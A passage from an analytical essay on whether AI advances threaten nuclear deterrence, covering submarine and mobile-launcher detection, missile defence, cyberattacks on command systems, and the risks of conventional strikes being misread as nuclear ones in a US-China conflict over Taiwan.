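Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that they think nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. AI could help find submarines by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But radar doesn't work through seawater, the oceans are getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would also have to find all of them at once, because a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

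Mobile launchers are probably more exposed, because AI is good at searching large numbers of images. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a satellite last photographed it two hours before a warhead lands. The launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 20,000 square kilometres. If AI removed every delay except a missile's flight time of about 30 minutes, the area would shrink to about 1,260 square kilometres, still far more than one warhead could cover. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the area. The launcher would be much more vulnerable if sensors could follow it continuously, but netting, decoys and attacks on satellites would make that harder.

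Missile defence looks even less promising. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years but still could not stop a Russian attack. Decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors, so an attacker can usually afford to overwhelm the defence.

He considers cyberattacks on nuclear command systems the most uncertain danger. OpenAI's success against the AI Security Institute's hardest test network makes this danger look more serious than it did in March. But nuclear networks have active defenders and backups, and an attacker can't test its software on them without risking discovery. Even a fully successful attack might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if Britain has been destroyed.

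Generous, Cook and Pruet, who are associated with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, are less confident. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), they point out that work on the first of a new class of American missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. AI might therefore find weaknesses faster than the United States could fix them. The researchers suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, though they admit that this could start an arms race.

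AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that AI-assisted research could weaken nuclear deterrence by the mid-2030s. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes how AI could make it affordable to build huge satellite networks, space-based missile defences and more accurate missiles. A rival would see most of this construction and have time to respond, but it might not notice better software for analysing data that the United States already collects. Winter-Levy therefore thinks software could create a more dangerous period of vulnerability.

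An attacker might also settle for destroying most of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Some strategists think that destroying 90 per cent would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. Others, including many American officials over the years, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If AI made it look possible to limit American losses in this way, American threats to fight for Taiwan might become more believable, but China would have more reason to fear a first strike.

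That fear could be dangerous even if mistaken. Rendall and colleagues warn that it might make states quick to fire in a crisis. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a state's confidence in its second strike will largely determine how recklessly it uses AI. A confident government can keep people in charge and wait for better information, while a frightened one may automate its warning systems or let local commanders launch without further orders.

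### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

A conventional war could also threaten nuclear forces by accident. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that some missiles, satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a country may misread an attack on them as an attack on its nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can reach Guam with either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American forces hunting DF-26 launchers to protect their bases might unintentionally destroy nuclear weapons. Chinese attacks on American satellites could blind the system that warns of a nuclear attack.

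AI could make such mistakes more likely by helping armed forces strike more launchers and command posts in less time. Chinese leaders might lose contact with part of their nuclear force within hours and have to guess whether the United States intended it. Cyber intrusions would be especially hard to interpret, because the access needed to read messages may also be enough to block them.

This complicates any attempt to restore the American military advantage with faster strikes on mainland China. In the earlier example, the United States would be willing to fight with a 60 per cent chance of success and a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war. If strikes on the mainland raised the chance of success to 70 per cent and the chance of nuclear war to 1 per cent, it would no longer be willing. Chinese leaders who understood this might be less deterred, even though the American plan had become more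 likely to work. Sinking the invasion fleet in the strait would carry less nuclear risk, but China could keep firing at American bases from launchers on the mainland.
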